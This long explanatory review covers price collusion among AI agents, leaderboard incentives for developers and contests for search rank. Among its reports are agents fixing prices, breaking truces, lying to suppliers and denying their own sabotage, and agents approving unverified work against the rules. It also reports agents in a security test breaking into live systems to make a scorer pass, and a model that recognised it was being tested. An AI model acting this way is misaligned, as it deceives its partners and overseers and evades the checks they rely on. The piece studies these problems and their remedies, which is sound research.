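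The other players' losses are harder to establish. Zeng and Rudzicz's equality index, which is 1 when everyone has earned the same, ended at 0.74 in games without tools, 0.60 with the channel and 0.69 with the hint. But the index would fall even if the partners gained and nobody else lost anything. The harm is clearer in the second game they tested, Cleanup, in which players pick apples, must keep a shared river clean for the apples to grow, and can freeze one another for a few turns. Once two players had a secret tool, the others' total scores almost stopped rising while the pair kept earning.

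The size of the gain in Liar's Bar probably depends partly on how well the models play. When small models challenge 98% of claims, bluffing is very risky, so a partner's promise not to challenge is very valuable. It might be less valuable among stronger players. The larger models took part only in the experiments on accepting the tools, so the researchers didn't measure the play of the models most likely to act for a business.

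### Markets that pay for profit

Colluding sellers can usually gain far more than contestants colluding over a fixed prize, because sellers can take money from customers while contestants can save only their own effort. Suppose two sellers each pay $10 per unit for a product, 100 customers are each willing to pay up to $14, and all of them buy from the cheaper seller. This is Bertrand competition, which drives the price down to about $10 and leaves almost no profit. If both sellers charge $14 and share the customers, each earns $200 a round. A seller that undercuts the other by a cent earns nearly $400, but only for one round.

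The threshold for the discount factor is again 0.5 with two sellers. With n equal sellers it is 1 − 1/n, because a seller with a smaller share of the cartel's profit has more to gain by taking all of it. The threshold rises to 0.67 with three sellers and 0.875 with eight. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which adding sellers reduced collusion among language models, though not with every increase in their number.

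Paying these two sellers for rank would remove their reason to fix prices. If both charged $14, they would tie, and the extra $200 would benefit neither. Either could then finish first by cutting its price by one cent. With three sellers, two might still collude against the third, and all three would have a new reason to damage one another's business. An organiser worried about high prices could still find rank rewards useful for discouraging price fixing.

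Concern about algorithms raising prices predates AI agents that can write to one another. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports findings that even simple pricing algorithms can make things more expensive. In the report that also described the turf war, Anthropic had three to eight Claude agents sell in a Bertrand market, each paying a wholesale price of 10 and trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

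Anthropic then removed every direct channel of communication between the agents. They could still see one another's prices on a public listings board, and they matched prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. It may well be, but identical sellers in fierce competition would also charge identical prices, just above 10. The size of the margin would distinguish collusion from competition, but Anthropic doesn't report it in its account of the game. The explicit deals in the first version are much stronger evidence of collusion.

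Anthropic attributes collusion to the tendency of copies of one model to act alike, which removes the differences that usually keep a market competitive. But acting alike doesn't always help the agents. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where they could talk, Claude agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which lowered everyone's reward.

### A year of vending machines

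The longest-running evidence comes from Vending-Bench Arena, Andon Labs' version of the vending-machine test in which several agents keep machines at the same location and can email one another under pseudonyms. At the AI Engineer conference in 2026, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said the company's tests aim to make the setting realistic and create incentives without forcing a model into any particular behaviour.

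The system prompt for the solo test, printed in *Vending-Bench 2*, tells the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" after a year. Andon Labs says that agents in the Arena may collaborate and trade, but that "all scoring is individual". If the Arena keeps the solo test's goal, its agents have a financial reason to raise prices together and no stated reason to care who finishes first. A cartel there would therefore be evidence about how agents compete for profit rather than for rank.

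In the first well-known cartel, in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 coordinated prices and bottled water rose to $3. Futurism reported that the same agent deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it. Raising a rival's costs can be profitable in a shared market, because the rival may have to charge more and lose customers.

In a later test, reported by Andon Labs in July, Claude Opus 5 competed on the same street as GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, Vending Times reported. Across all runs, Andon counted 11 truces broken by Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 had noted at one point that fixing prices might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels,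 but it later made similar proposals, such as dividing up the products or setting price floors.

Under the simple model, an agent that wants profit and doesn't fear retaliation would propose a price floor and then undercut it. The agents also knew that the business would end after a year, which on the strictest version of the theory should have stopped any cartel from forming. But Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games.

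Claude Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times in four games against GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, and never took part. Ten games is a small sample, but if the six games with cartels had fallen at random among the ten, the chance of all six being Opus 5's would be 1 in 210, so luck is a poor explanation. The change of opponents is a better one, since neither GPT-6 Sol nor Grok 4.7 colluded and an agent can't form a cartel alone. But the rejections in Opus 5.5's own reasoning suggest that a lack of partners was not the only reason.

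A model can evidently learn to avoid cartels and still make money dishonestly in other ways. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. GPT-6 Sol, which won three of the four games, also lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for.

The tendency to collude also has not faded steadily from one Claude model to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8, released between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, still joined cartels, but less than earlier models did, and made less money. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5's conduct as a step back towards the earlier models.

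Good conduct may also depend on whether a model thinks the market is real. In November, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported Andon's finding that Claude Fable 5.2 knew it was in a test and remembered details from the paper describing it. When a supplier went bankrupt, the model suspected a set-up. Andon's September post doesn't attribute the refusals of Opus 5.5, a different model, to such suspicion. But an agent that expects an examiner to read its emails has more reason to avoid price-fixing than it would in an ordinary market.

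### Does collusion end when the reward does?

An organiser that discovers collusion could remove the incentive, replace one of the agents or punish both. Cahyono tried all three on pairs of agents that approve each other's work, rather than on rivals, in a game that Shi and colleagues had designed earlier in 2026.

In each episode, two agents each check a piece of Python code for bugs. They exchange short messages, then each accepts or rejects the other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only if it has seen the other's complete work log. The log runs to thousands of characters and messages are limited to 200, so an agent that follows the rules must reject. But the agents earn 10 points for each verdict that matches the quality of the work, and the work is usually good. After a few episodes, most pairs start accepting without the log. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive when both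 agents do so.

Unlike a seller in a cartel, who needs the others to keep their prices high too, an agent in this game earns points by accepting even if its partner always rejects. The agents don't have to trust each other, and neither would gain by betraying the other. Some pairs do make explicit agreements, but the behaviour could also be a shortcut that each agent learns separately.

Cahyono waited until a pair of agents had accepted each other's work twice, saved their history, and restarted the pair from that point under different conditions. The experiment used 15 histories for each of three models. The table shows how often both agents kept accepting each other's work.

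| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

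Pairs of agents that never received a reward didn't collude, so the reward started the collusion. Ending the rewards later made little difference. One Gemini agent noted that the rewards had ended, wrote that it was "torn", and agreed to collude anyway.

The penalty's failure is more surprising, because ten points should be enough to make accepting unverified work a losing choice, given how often the work is correct. But the agents saw only a lower reward and had just four episodes to work out why. An audit message that named the violation worked well on GPT-6-Luna but only slightly on the other two. So a penalty that would deter a perfectly rational agent may do little if the agent can't tell what it is for.

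Replacing one agent stopped the pair from jointly accepting unverified work, but only while the reward was off. The agent that stayed kept accepting unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model, while the newcomer never did. When the reward was turned back on, the newcomer soon learned to accept it too. Among GPT-6-Luna pairs, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs. When both agents were new, it appeared that quickly in two of 15. Collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs even when the newcomer was a different model. Cahyono notes that older pricing programs that learn by trial and error are easier to disrupt because each one's strategy fits the particular rival it trained with.

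Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion every time, but removing only part of them, such as past messages or private notes, usually didn't. The simplest remedy was to lift the message limit so that agents could send the whole log. Cahyono then planted faulty work to test whether the colluders would approve it. They accepted it in only two of 135 cases, which shows that they had remained able and willing to check work, even though they had stopped following a rule they couldn't satisfy.

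These results may not carry over to price cartels. Cahyono also tried a pricing game and an auction with GPT-6-Luna, but neither gave a usable test. New agents in those markets did not compete by default, so Cahyono could not tell whether a cartel had persisted or a new pair would have behaved the same way.

### Paying for evidence instead of results

Impossible tasks can also lead agents to coordinate outside a research game. In July 2026, agents in an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI used a software package repository as a shared message board and together broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) recounts the incident. The evaluation group METR investigated it and found that the agents were trying to make the scoring program pass tasks that nobody could solve, which put them in conflict with the organiser rather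 than one another.

Luo and colleagues used the same work-approval game as Cahyono, with five rounds of messages in each episode instead of two, to ask whether training could prevent collusion. They first show why a penalty for bad results is a weak remedy. Suppose an agent hasn't seen the log, and its partner's work is correct with probability p. Rejecting earns −1 if the work is correct and +1 if it is faulty. Accepting earns +1 if the work is correct and −(1 + λ) if it is faulty, where λ is an extra penalty for approving bad work. The agent does better by rejecting only if

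λ > (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

| Chance that the partner's work is correct | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 4 |
| 87% | 11 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

The agents in the study were correct about 87% of the time. As agents improve, faulty work becomes rarer, so the penalty for approving it has to grow without limit to remain effective. Mild penalties would therefore fail with the most capable agents, the ones a business would be most inclined to let check each other.

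PROVE, the training method that Luo and colleagues propose, scores a verdict given without the log at −1 for accepting and 0 for rejecting, regardless of whether it is right. Once the log has arrived, a correct verdict earns +1 and a wrong one −1. These scores make rejecting the better choice at any value of p when the log is missing, while making proper checking better than rejecting everything when the log is available. The method also rewards each message and private note according to the verdicts it affects, and rewards the agent separately for solving its own task so that learning to review carefully doesn't make it a worse programmer.

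The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B in this way on fewer than 200 interactions. On ten new sequences of ten episodes each, the share of collusive episodes fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, with no detectable change in how often the agents solved their tasks. When the message limit allowed the agents to send complete logs, the share of verdicts that accepted work with the log available rose from 40.5% to 50.5%, so the model had not simply learned to reject work.

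The agents still received the old points during play, which counted rejecting good work as a mistake, but training changed how they responded. Agents that wrote themselves a note relaxing the rule acted on it in the next episode 72% of the time before training and 9% of the time afterwards. PROVE and Cahyono's penalty both punished acceptance without the log. PROVE may have succeeded where the penalty mostly failed because it changed the model itself beforehand, while Cahyono's agents had to infer a new rule from a few low scores in the middle of a task.

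A trained agent also followed the rule when paired with an untrained model that accepted everything, but the untrained model didn't improve. An organiser could therefore protect only the agents that it or their developers had trained.

The method also needs a reliable check on the evidence. Here a short program can search the messages for the log's text to check whether it arrived. To train rivals not to ease off together, an organiser would need a similar check on whether an agent had held back. The ranking can't provide one, because somebody still finishes first when every contestant makes half the usual effort.

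## How do leaderboards change what AI developers build and submit?

The contestant on an AI leaderboard is usually the developer, which decides what to train a model for, how many versions to test and which one to publish. The value of each decision depends on how the leaderboard turns votes into scores.

### From votes to scores

According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the site reveals the models' names count towards the ranking. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every AI model has a single strength, and that the chance of A's answer beating B's depends only on their strengths, a and b:

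P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Arena converts these strengths to the scale used for chess ratings, where the same formula becomes 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) and d is A's lead in points. A model with 1,500 points should beat one with 1,450 in 57% of votes.

The software looks for the scores that make the recorded votes most likely, and it doesn't need votes on every pair of models. If A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%, each gap is about 70 points, so A should beat C in 69% of votes even if no visitor has compared them. The drawback is that votes between B and C can change A's place on the leaderboard.

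The method also assumes that a model's strength stays the same whatever visitors ask about. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated four models while the mix of tasks gradually changed, and found that retiring one halfway through changed the final ranking. On the real site, Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models but officially listed only 47 as retired. Since July 2025, Arena has given more weight to votes on rarely shown models to correct for this kind of imbalance, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

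Every score also contains some luck. If a model has 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the luck) is about 11 points, and with 3,000 votes it is about 6.

### Publishing the best of many

Suppose a developer privately tests ten equally good variants of a model and publishes the one with the highest score. On average, that score exceeds the model's true score by about 1.54 standard errors, or 17 points if each variant has 1,000 votes. On the September 2026 list described earlier, 17 points was two thirds of the gap between first and 20th place.

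| Equally good variants tested | Average gain with 1,000 votes each | Average gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 13 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

This gain shrinks as new votes come in. If the leaderboard kept the winner's 1,000 test votes and added 2,000 new ones, the gain would fall from 17 points to about 6. It would disappear entirely if the leaderboard discarded the test votes.

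In practice, though, variants are rarely equally good. Suppose the true scores of the ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the standard deviation from luck is the usual 11. The top variant will score about 35 points above the average, and about 27 of those points will reflect true differences in quality. Private testing can therefore help a developer find a better model, or at least one that Arena's voters prefer.

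Luck inflates the top score even when nobody tests privately, because the model that ranks first among many has probably been lucky. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. They repeatedly drew a random sample of the problems, ranked 173 models on it, and checked how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. Two models shared the lead with 79.2%, and they estimate that luck accounted for 0.9 percentage points of that. They could not clearly tell the top 13 models apart.

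The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The Ladder mechanism, a rule that ignores small improvements, would probably have rejected many of them. The comparison is rough, because the estimate comes from a single snapshot and earlier record-holders had fewer rivals. Keeping the test questions secret would not remove this kind of inflation, because it comes from chance, not cheating.

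### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* brought private testing to wide attention in April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. The team identified 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, ten from Google in the first three months of the year, and none from academic laboratories.

To find out how much private testing helps, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. But each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, and two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. Luck can therefore move a model several places, but the 17-point gap overstates the average gain from testing two copies, which would be about 6 points. The researchers also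 entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. Two equally good models would differ by that much only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring one.

The study's simulations suggested much larger gains, about 100 points for testing ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for testing 20 in another. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is close to the 14 points in the table above, so it seems a fair estimate of the gain from luck. It excludes what a developer gains by finding the variant that voters truly prefer, which Arena regards as an improvement rather than a distortion.

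The two sides also disagreed about whether the rules had been open. LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran the site at the time, had published a policy that let developers test unreleased models anonymously. Arena says that any developer could test as many variants as the system could handle. But it promised to state this explicitly in future, which suggests that the old policy wasn't entirely clear. A developer that didn't know it could test 27 variants would have been at a disadvantage even if nobody had meant to exclude it.

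### Training for the voters

Developers also learn from private tests what visitors ask. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data from the site. Some of this data helps predict future prompts, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, the next month.

The researchers trained three copies of a model on the same amount of data but varied how much of it came from Arena. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena's visitors, and tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

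| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The training made the model much better at the kind of request people make on Arena without teaching it more of what MMLU measures. Arena objects that an AI judge, not human visitors, scored the ArenaHard answers. That is a good reason not to expect the same gain on the live leaderboard, but it doesn't explain why the scores on the two tests changed so differently.

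Meta's Llama 4 is a public example of a model tuned for voters. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, a version that Meta had labelled experimental came second on the leaderboard, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many people still assumed that it was the model they would be able to use, but the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style that voters had seen. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operator described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. Meta had 27 variants to choose from, so luck may also have helped its ranking, but it would not explain the difference in style.

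Arena has since changed its rules. The October 2026 version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a score before its model's public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the model if they differ. It also marks any privately tested model "preliminary" until the model has collected enough new votes. Arena had first planned to use this mark only for developers that tested more than ten variants at once. The April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let developers choose a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) when Arena tested a public model, but the October version no longer mentions this.

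Arena still lets developers test many variants and keep the results private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had called for a ban on withdrawing scores and a strict limit on private variants, perhaps three at a time, but Arena has adopted neither. The current rules make it harder for a developer to win votes with one model and release another, but a developer can still tune a model to please voters if it releases that same model to its customers.

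### Raising a model's rank without changing the model

A developer's supporters could also try to manipulate the votes. Fleisig and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models, without changing the live rankings.

| Method | What the manipulator does | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting | Votes against their real preference to help a favourite | 20 places |
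| Strategic prompting | Votes honestly, but asks only about things the favourite does well | 15 places |
| Strategic nomination | Enters extra copies of some other model | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting together | Does both | 45 places |

Strategic voting and nomination work because, as Fleisig and colleagues explain, the Bradley–Terry model behaves like the Borda count, an election rule that scores each candidate by how many others it beats. Under such a rule, who comes out ahead depends partly on which other candidates are running. This happens even when nobody is trying to manipulate the leaderboard. In the same data, including or excluding one developer's family of models moved some other models by up to four places.

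The largest rises are far from typical. Nomination usually moved a model by one to seven places, and the combined method moved only nine of the 55 models by more than ten. The voting and prompting tests also added as many as 10,000 votes, a tenth of the whole dataset. The number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total on the board. Fleisig and colleagues found that a rise of two or three places took up to 2% of the votes. On Arena's text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes, that would be about 100,000. Arena's specialised boards, for code or search, are much smaller and would be easier to manipulate.

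The main results for strategic voting also assume that voters can tell which model wrote each response. In a separate test, the researchers correctly identified models with openly released weights more than 80% of the time, but proprietary models only about 40% to 50% of the time. Wrong guesses would waste some of a manipulator's votes, so the voting results are closer to an upper limit for proprietary models. Strategic prompting doesn't require identifying the models, and it is hard to distinguish from ordinary use because each vote is sincere.

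Arena already filters out requests that try to reveal a model's identity. Since September 2025, it has also filtered out votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. Fleisig and colleagues suggest requiring voters to log in, limiting how many comparisons they can skip, and grouping similar requests so that no single kind dominates. They also propose giving more weight to wins by models with good records, to counter nomination. This weighting cut the largest possible rise from 15 places to eight but slightly increased the average possible rise, from 2.74 to 2.81.

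Hays and colleagues propose a way to limit what developers gain by entering copies of their own model. Each developer ranks its own entries in advance. If the votes disagree with that order, every entry involved gets the lowest of their scores. Suppose a developer enters two identical copies and ranks the first higher. If the second scores higher by luck, its score is lowered to match the first's, so the developer gains almost nothing from the extra entry.

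### Do developers end up building the same model?

If every developer trains for the same leaderboard, their models might become alike. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studies this with a game in which each developer divides its investment among skills such as mathematics and coding. Each developer's payoff is its average chance of beating a rival, with some skills counting for more than others, minus the cost of the investment. The reward therefore depends on performance relative to rivals, but it is not strictly a prize for rank.

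In one example, two developers compete on two equally weighted skills. Each is four times as productive in one skill as in the other, but their strong skills differ. In equilibrium, each invests one unit in its strong skill and nothing in its weak one. Each then wins two thirds of the comparisons in its own speciality and a third of those in its rival's. A little more investment in the strong skill would raise a developer's win rate by just enough to cover the cost, while the same investment in the weak skill would raise it by only half as much.

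If both developers had the same strong skill, then under the same equations each would invest 1.25 units in it and nothing in the other skill. They would build identical models, and each would still win half the time despite investing a quarter more. They invest more because, as in Lazear and Rosen's model, extra effort raises the chance of winning more when the contest is even.

Developers with different strengths may still build similar models. In another example, two developers with very different methods end up with almost the same mix of skills, partly because the leaderboard gives one skill 65% of the weight. An organiser can therefore make developers' models more or less alike through the weights it chooses.

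Raman and colleagues compared these predictions with Arena's scores from March 2024 to September 2026. After adjusting for each developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty, they found no profile that all developers shared. Google's and Meta's models were relatively good at creative writing and long conversations, and relatively weak at coding and mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic fell into a different group. But only 29 of 104 developer-category combinations stayed on the same side of average in every quarter, so many of the differences were temporary.

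Developers also tended to improve most where they were furthest behind. For each extra 10 points by which a developer trailed the best rival in a category, its next model improved there by about 4.8 points more. Some of this must be luck, because an unluckily low score tends to be followed by a higher one, but the researchers' checks suggest that luck does not explain all of it.

Between July 2024 and September 2026, the score gap between the leaderboard's top model and its 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, and the gap between the top model and the 50th fell by 66%. So a lucky score or a few well-placed votes can now move a model past more rivals than before. The value of first place itself is less clear. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, models within 150 points of Arena's leader handled 70% of the text, and use spread across more developers over time.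 This would fit a market where customers want a model near the top but not necessarily the one in first place.

None of this shows that leaderboards caused the changes. Developers also copy one another's methods and compete for the same customers, which could make their models equally good without any public ranking.

### When developers train for the test

In Raman and colleagues' game, every investment makes a model better at something. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) instead assumes that developers can spend money on training that raises a benchmark score without improving the model's underlying quality. The benchmark's designer chooses the rules first, and the developers then decide how much to spend. One rule Chen and colleagues analyse, "tune-before-test", gives every model the same practice on the benchmark's tasks before scoring it, so that developers gain less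 from supplying that practice themselves.

Keeping the test questions private is a more common precaution, but a private test can still reward the wrong skills. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports a simulation in which switching from public to private questions narrowed the gap between models' scores and users' satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks but widened it on the other three. On those three, the private questions happened to give more credit for skills that developers had already concentrated on.

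Most benchmarks give every question equal weight, which rewards developers for working on whichever questions are easiest to improve. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) estimates that half of the questions it studied respond best to supervised learning, in which a model imitates example answers, and only 14% to pretraining, the long first stage of training on large amounts of text. Equal weights would therefore push developers towards the questions that respond best to supervised learning. The paper proposes setting weights that account for developers' incentives, and uses surveys of workers to estimate which tasks people would most like AI to do well.

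### How much of a higher rank is a better model?

A model can rise on a leaderboard because its developer submitted a variant that scored well by luck, because it suits voters' tastes or because it is more capable. None of these studies measures how much each contributed to a real model's rise, but their results give a rough idea of how large each effect is.

Luck adds the least to a model's score. If a developer tests 50 equally good variants with 1,000 votes each, the top scorer gains only about 25 points from luck, and most of that disappears with fresh votes. A 50-point lead that remains after thousands of fresh votes is almost certainly not luck. But luck can easily decide the order at the top of the board, where the leading three models were one or two points apart in September 2026. Arena now publishes a range of possible ranks beside each model's position and treats models whose ranges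 overlap as tied.

Training a model to suit Arena's voters could raise its score much more than picking the luckiest of 50 variants. In the training experiment, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, which is equivalent to about 200 points on Arena's scale, with no gain on MMLU. The effect on the live leaderboard is probably smaller, because the experiment used a machine judge and leading developers already train on similar data. But even a quarter of that 200-point gain would be twice the gain from picking the luckiest variant.

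Whether such a gain makes a model better depends on who uses it. LMArena argues that it is good to help models suit millions of people's preferences, and this is often true for people who ask the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask. The argument is weaker when voters can't check what they are told, as with El and Zou's simulated customers, who never saw the product descriptions. A developer could show that its model had improved in other ways with better results on tests it had not trained the model for. Heavy use by paying customers would be weaker evidence, because many may have chosen the model for its rank.

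## What does competition for search rank do to the text that agents write?

A web publisher can respond to a ranking much faster than an AI developer can, because it only has to rewrite a page. Researchers model this as a repeated contest in which several authors write pages for the same query and the search engine ranks them. The authors see the order and one another's text, then revise before the next ranking. They don't know the ranking rule and have to infer it from which pages win.

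### When ranking by relevance backfires

Search engines traditionally order pages by how likely each is to be relevant, a rule called the probability ranking principle. The rule works well for a fixed collection of pages, but Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017) showed in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* that it can serve readers poorly once authors respond to it.

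Suppose two authors each write one page about bicycles. Of every 100 searches, 70 are about buying a bicycle and 30 are about repairing one. An author earns a point whenever their page comes first and answers the query. If both write about buying, they split the 70 buying searches and earn 35 points each. Switching to repairs would earn only 30, so neither switches, and the 30 repair searches go unanswered. In this simple example, no other ranking rule would do better.

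That changes if a page can cover both topics. Suppose a mixed page is worth 0.9 points to either kind of reader, because the reader has to find the right part. When someone searches for one topic, relevance ranking always puts a page devoted to that topic above a mixed page. An author who switched to a mixed page would therefore win only the repair searches, worth 27 points, so both authors would still write about buying.

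If the engine puts a mixed page above a buying page in 40% of the searches about buying, both authors do best by writing mixed pages, and readers get 90 points of value instead of 70. The engine never has to show anyone the less relevant page, because the prospect of losing to a mixed page keeps both authors from writing a page about buying alone.

Differences in skill cause a similar problem. A good all-round writer may crowd a specialist out of the only topic they write well and leave another topic uncovered. In the worst case, relevance ranking gives readers about half of the best achievable value. With two authors, tossing a coin between pages of similar quality guarantees at least 59% of that value.

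These results assume that an author gains exactly when a reader does, which rules out misleading text. Relevance ranking is also more stable. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (2018) proves, in a related model, that authors who keep making changes that raise their own payoffs eventually reach an equilibrium.

### Students who imitated the winner

Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, ran the contest with 52 students and 31 queries. Usually five students competed on each query for eight rounds, writing pages of up to 150 words and earning course credit for ranking high. Losing pages gradually came to resemble earlier winners, for example in how many of the query's words they used, while winners changed their pages little.

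Imitating the winner makes sense for an author who sees only the order. Suppose the ranking depends on length alone and one length is ideal. If a 100-word page beats a 60-word page, the ideal must be above 60 words, so the loser should write more. Real ranking rules are more complicated, but a loser has little other information.

The imitation was regular enough to predict winners. In rounds where a previous loser won, a program that tracked how losers had changed their pages correctly labelled 88% of the pages as winners or losers, without access to the ranking rule. Labelling every page a loser would have been correct for 75%.

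Fewer pages were relevant by the end, but competition may not be the main reason. From the second round, the organisers also rewarded pages for differing from a relevant example they had supplied, and students responded by adding noise and irrelevant information. Keyword stuffing, the excessive repetition of words from the query, became more common after the fifth round, when the organisers widened the gap between first and last place from a third of a point to a full point. A larger prize spread should encourage anything that raises rank, good or bad, but without a comparison group, the timing only suggests that the wider gap contributed to the increase.

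### Language models as authors

*White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models* (2025) entered prompted language models in contests against students, and the best models promoted their pages more successfully than the students did. Later experiments replaced the students with models. *CSP* and *RLRF* used small models that wrote short pages. In *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026), a language model did the ranking as well as the writing.

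| Experiment | Authors | Pages per query | Rounds | Ranking rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CSP* | Copies of one model with different personas | 4 or 5 | 30 | Similarity of meaning or wording to the query |
| *RLRF* | One trained agent and four untrained ones | 5 | 30 | Similarity of meaning or wording to the query |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini, rewriting pages for every author | 5 to 10 | 20 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |

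The agents in *CSP* imitated winners, as people do, and their pages were more alike than those from a contest among students. The difference in outright copying was small at first. After seven rounds, an average of 3.8 of the four student pages were distinct, compared with 3.75 or 3.6 of the agents' pages, depending on the prompt. By the end of a longer contest among five Gemma agents, only about half the pages were distinct. But all the agents in a contest used the same model, so their pages would probably have been fairly similar even without competition.

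Human raters scored the agents' winning pages higher than the students' for quality (2.3 to 2.7 on a scale of 0 to 3, against 2.05 to 2.15) but slightly lower for relevance. Telling the agents not to copy made the pages more varied but lowered quality and relevance in most rounds, so imitation can spread good material as well as reduce variety.

Training made some agents much better at winning. In *RLRF*, a Mistral agent trained on simulated contests came first in 60% of rounds against four untrained agents running on other models, compared with the 20% expected by chance. When the researchers trained it only on ranked versions of a page written without rivals, it won 29% of rounds, so much of its advantage seems to have come from learning how competitors behave. Trained agents running on other models were less successful. Those on Gemma and Qwen won about a third of rounds, and one on Llama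 did no better than its best rival.

The trained Mistral agent's pages were also more relevant than the untrained agents' pages in the first round. The gap had narrowed by round 30, as all the agents moved towards similar, highly relevant pages. Competition seems to have improved relevance here, unlike in the student contest.

A page can become more relevant while straying from what its author meant to say. In the first four rounds, more than half the sentences still followed from the original page, and in most rounds the trained agent's text stayed closer to the original than its untrained rivals' text. But this measure can't distinguish a helpful new fact from an invented one.

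Gao and colleagues checked directly for inventions. In each round of their simulation, a program found the five features that best separated the top tenth of pages from the rest. GPT-5.4-mini then rewrote about 29% of the other pages to match the top pages on those features. Because the researchers built in this imitation, the experiment can show how it changes the pages but not whether agents would choose to imitate.

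Competition for search rank had little effect on the average quality or variety of the text that agents wrote. But resemblance to the winners became a poorer sign of quality in all six subject areas. For news, the correlation between resemblance and quality was weak even at the start, and it fell from 0.16 to 0.06. That drop of 0.10 compares with a drop of 0.04 when the model rewrote pages to match randomly chosen targets.

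An audit found fabrication in 3.4% of rewrites, despite instructions to preserve facts and invent nothing. A page that never won would go through about six rewrites in 20 rounds. If each rewrite carried the same risk and nobody corrected the errors, about 18% of such pages would contain a fabrication by the end.

These inventions look more like carelessness than strategy. The ranking rules in *CSP* and *RLRF* compared a page with the query, so a false claim had no particular advantage over a true one. Lying may help an agent more when a language model decides which product to recommend.

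### When a language model writes the answer

An AI search engine typically retrieves a set of pages and passes them to a language model, which writes an answer and cites some of them. A publisher has to get its page retrieved and then used by the model. The prize is a mention or a citation, and an answer may contain several or none. A high rank still helps. In Gao and colleagues' simulation, a cited page had a better rank than an uncited one about 85% of the time.

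The choice of judge can also affect who writes the pages. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) points to evidence that language models used for ranking favour text written by language models. That gives human authors a reason to have a language model write their pages, even if the pages they write themselves are just as useful.

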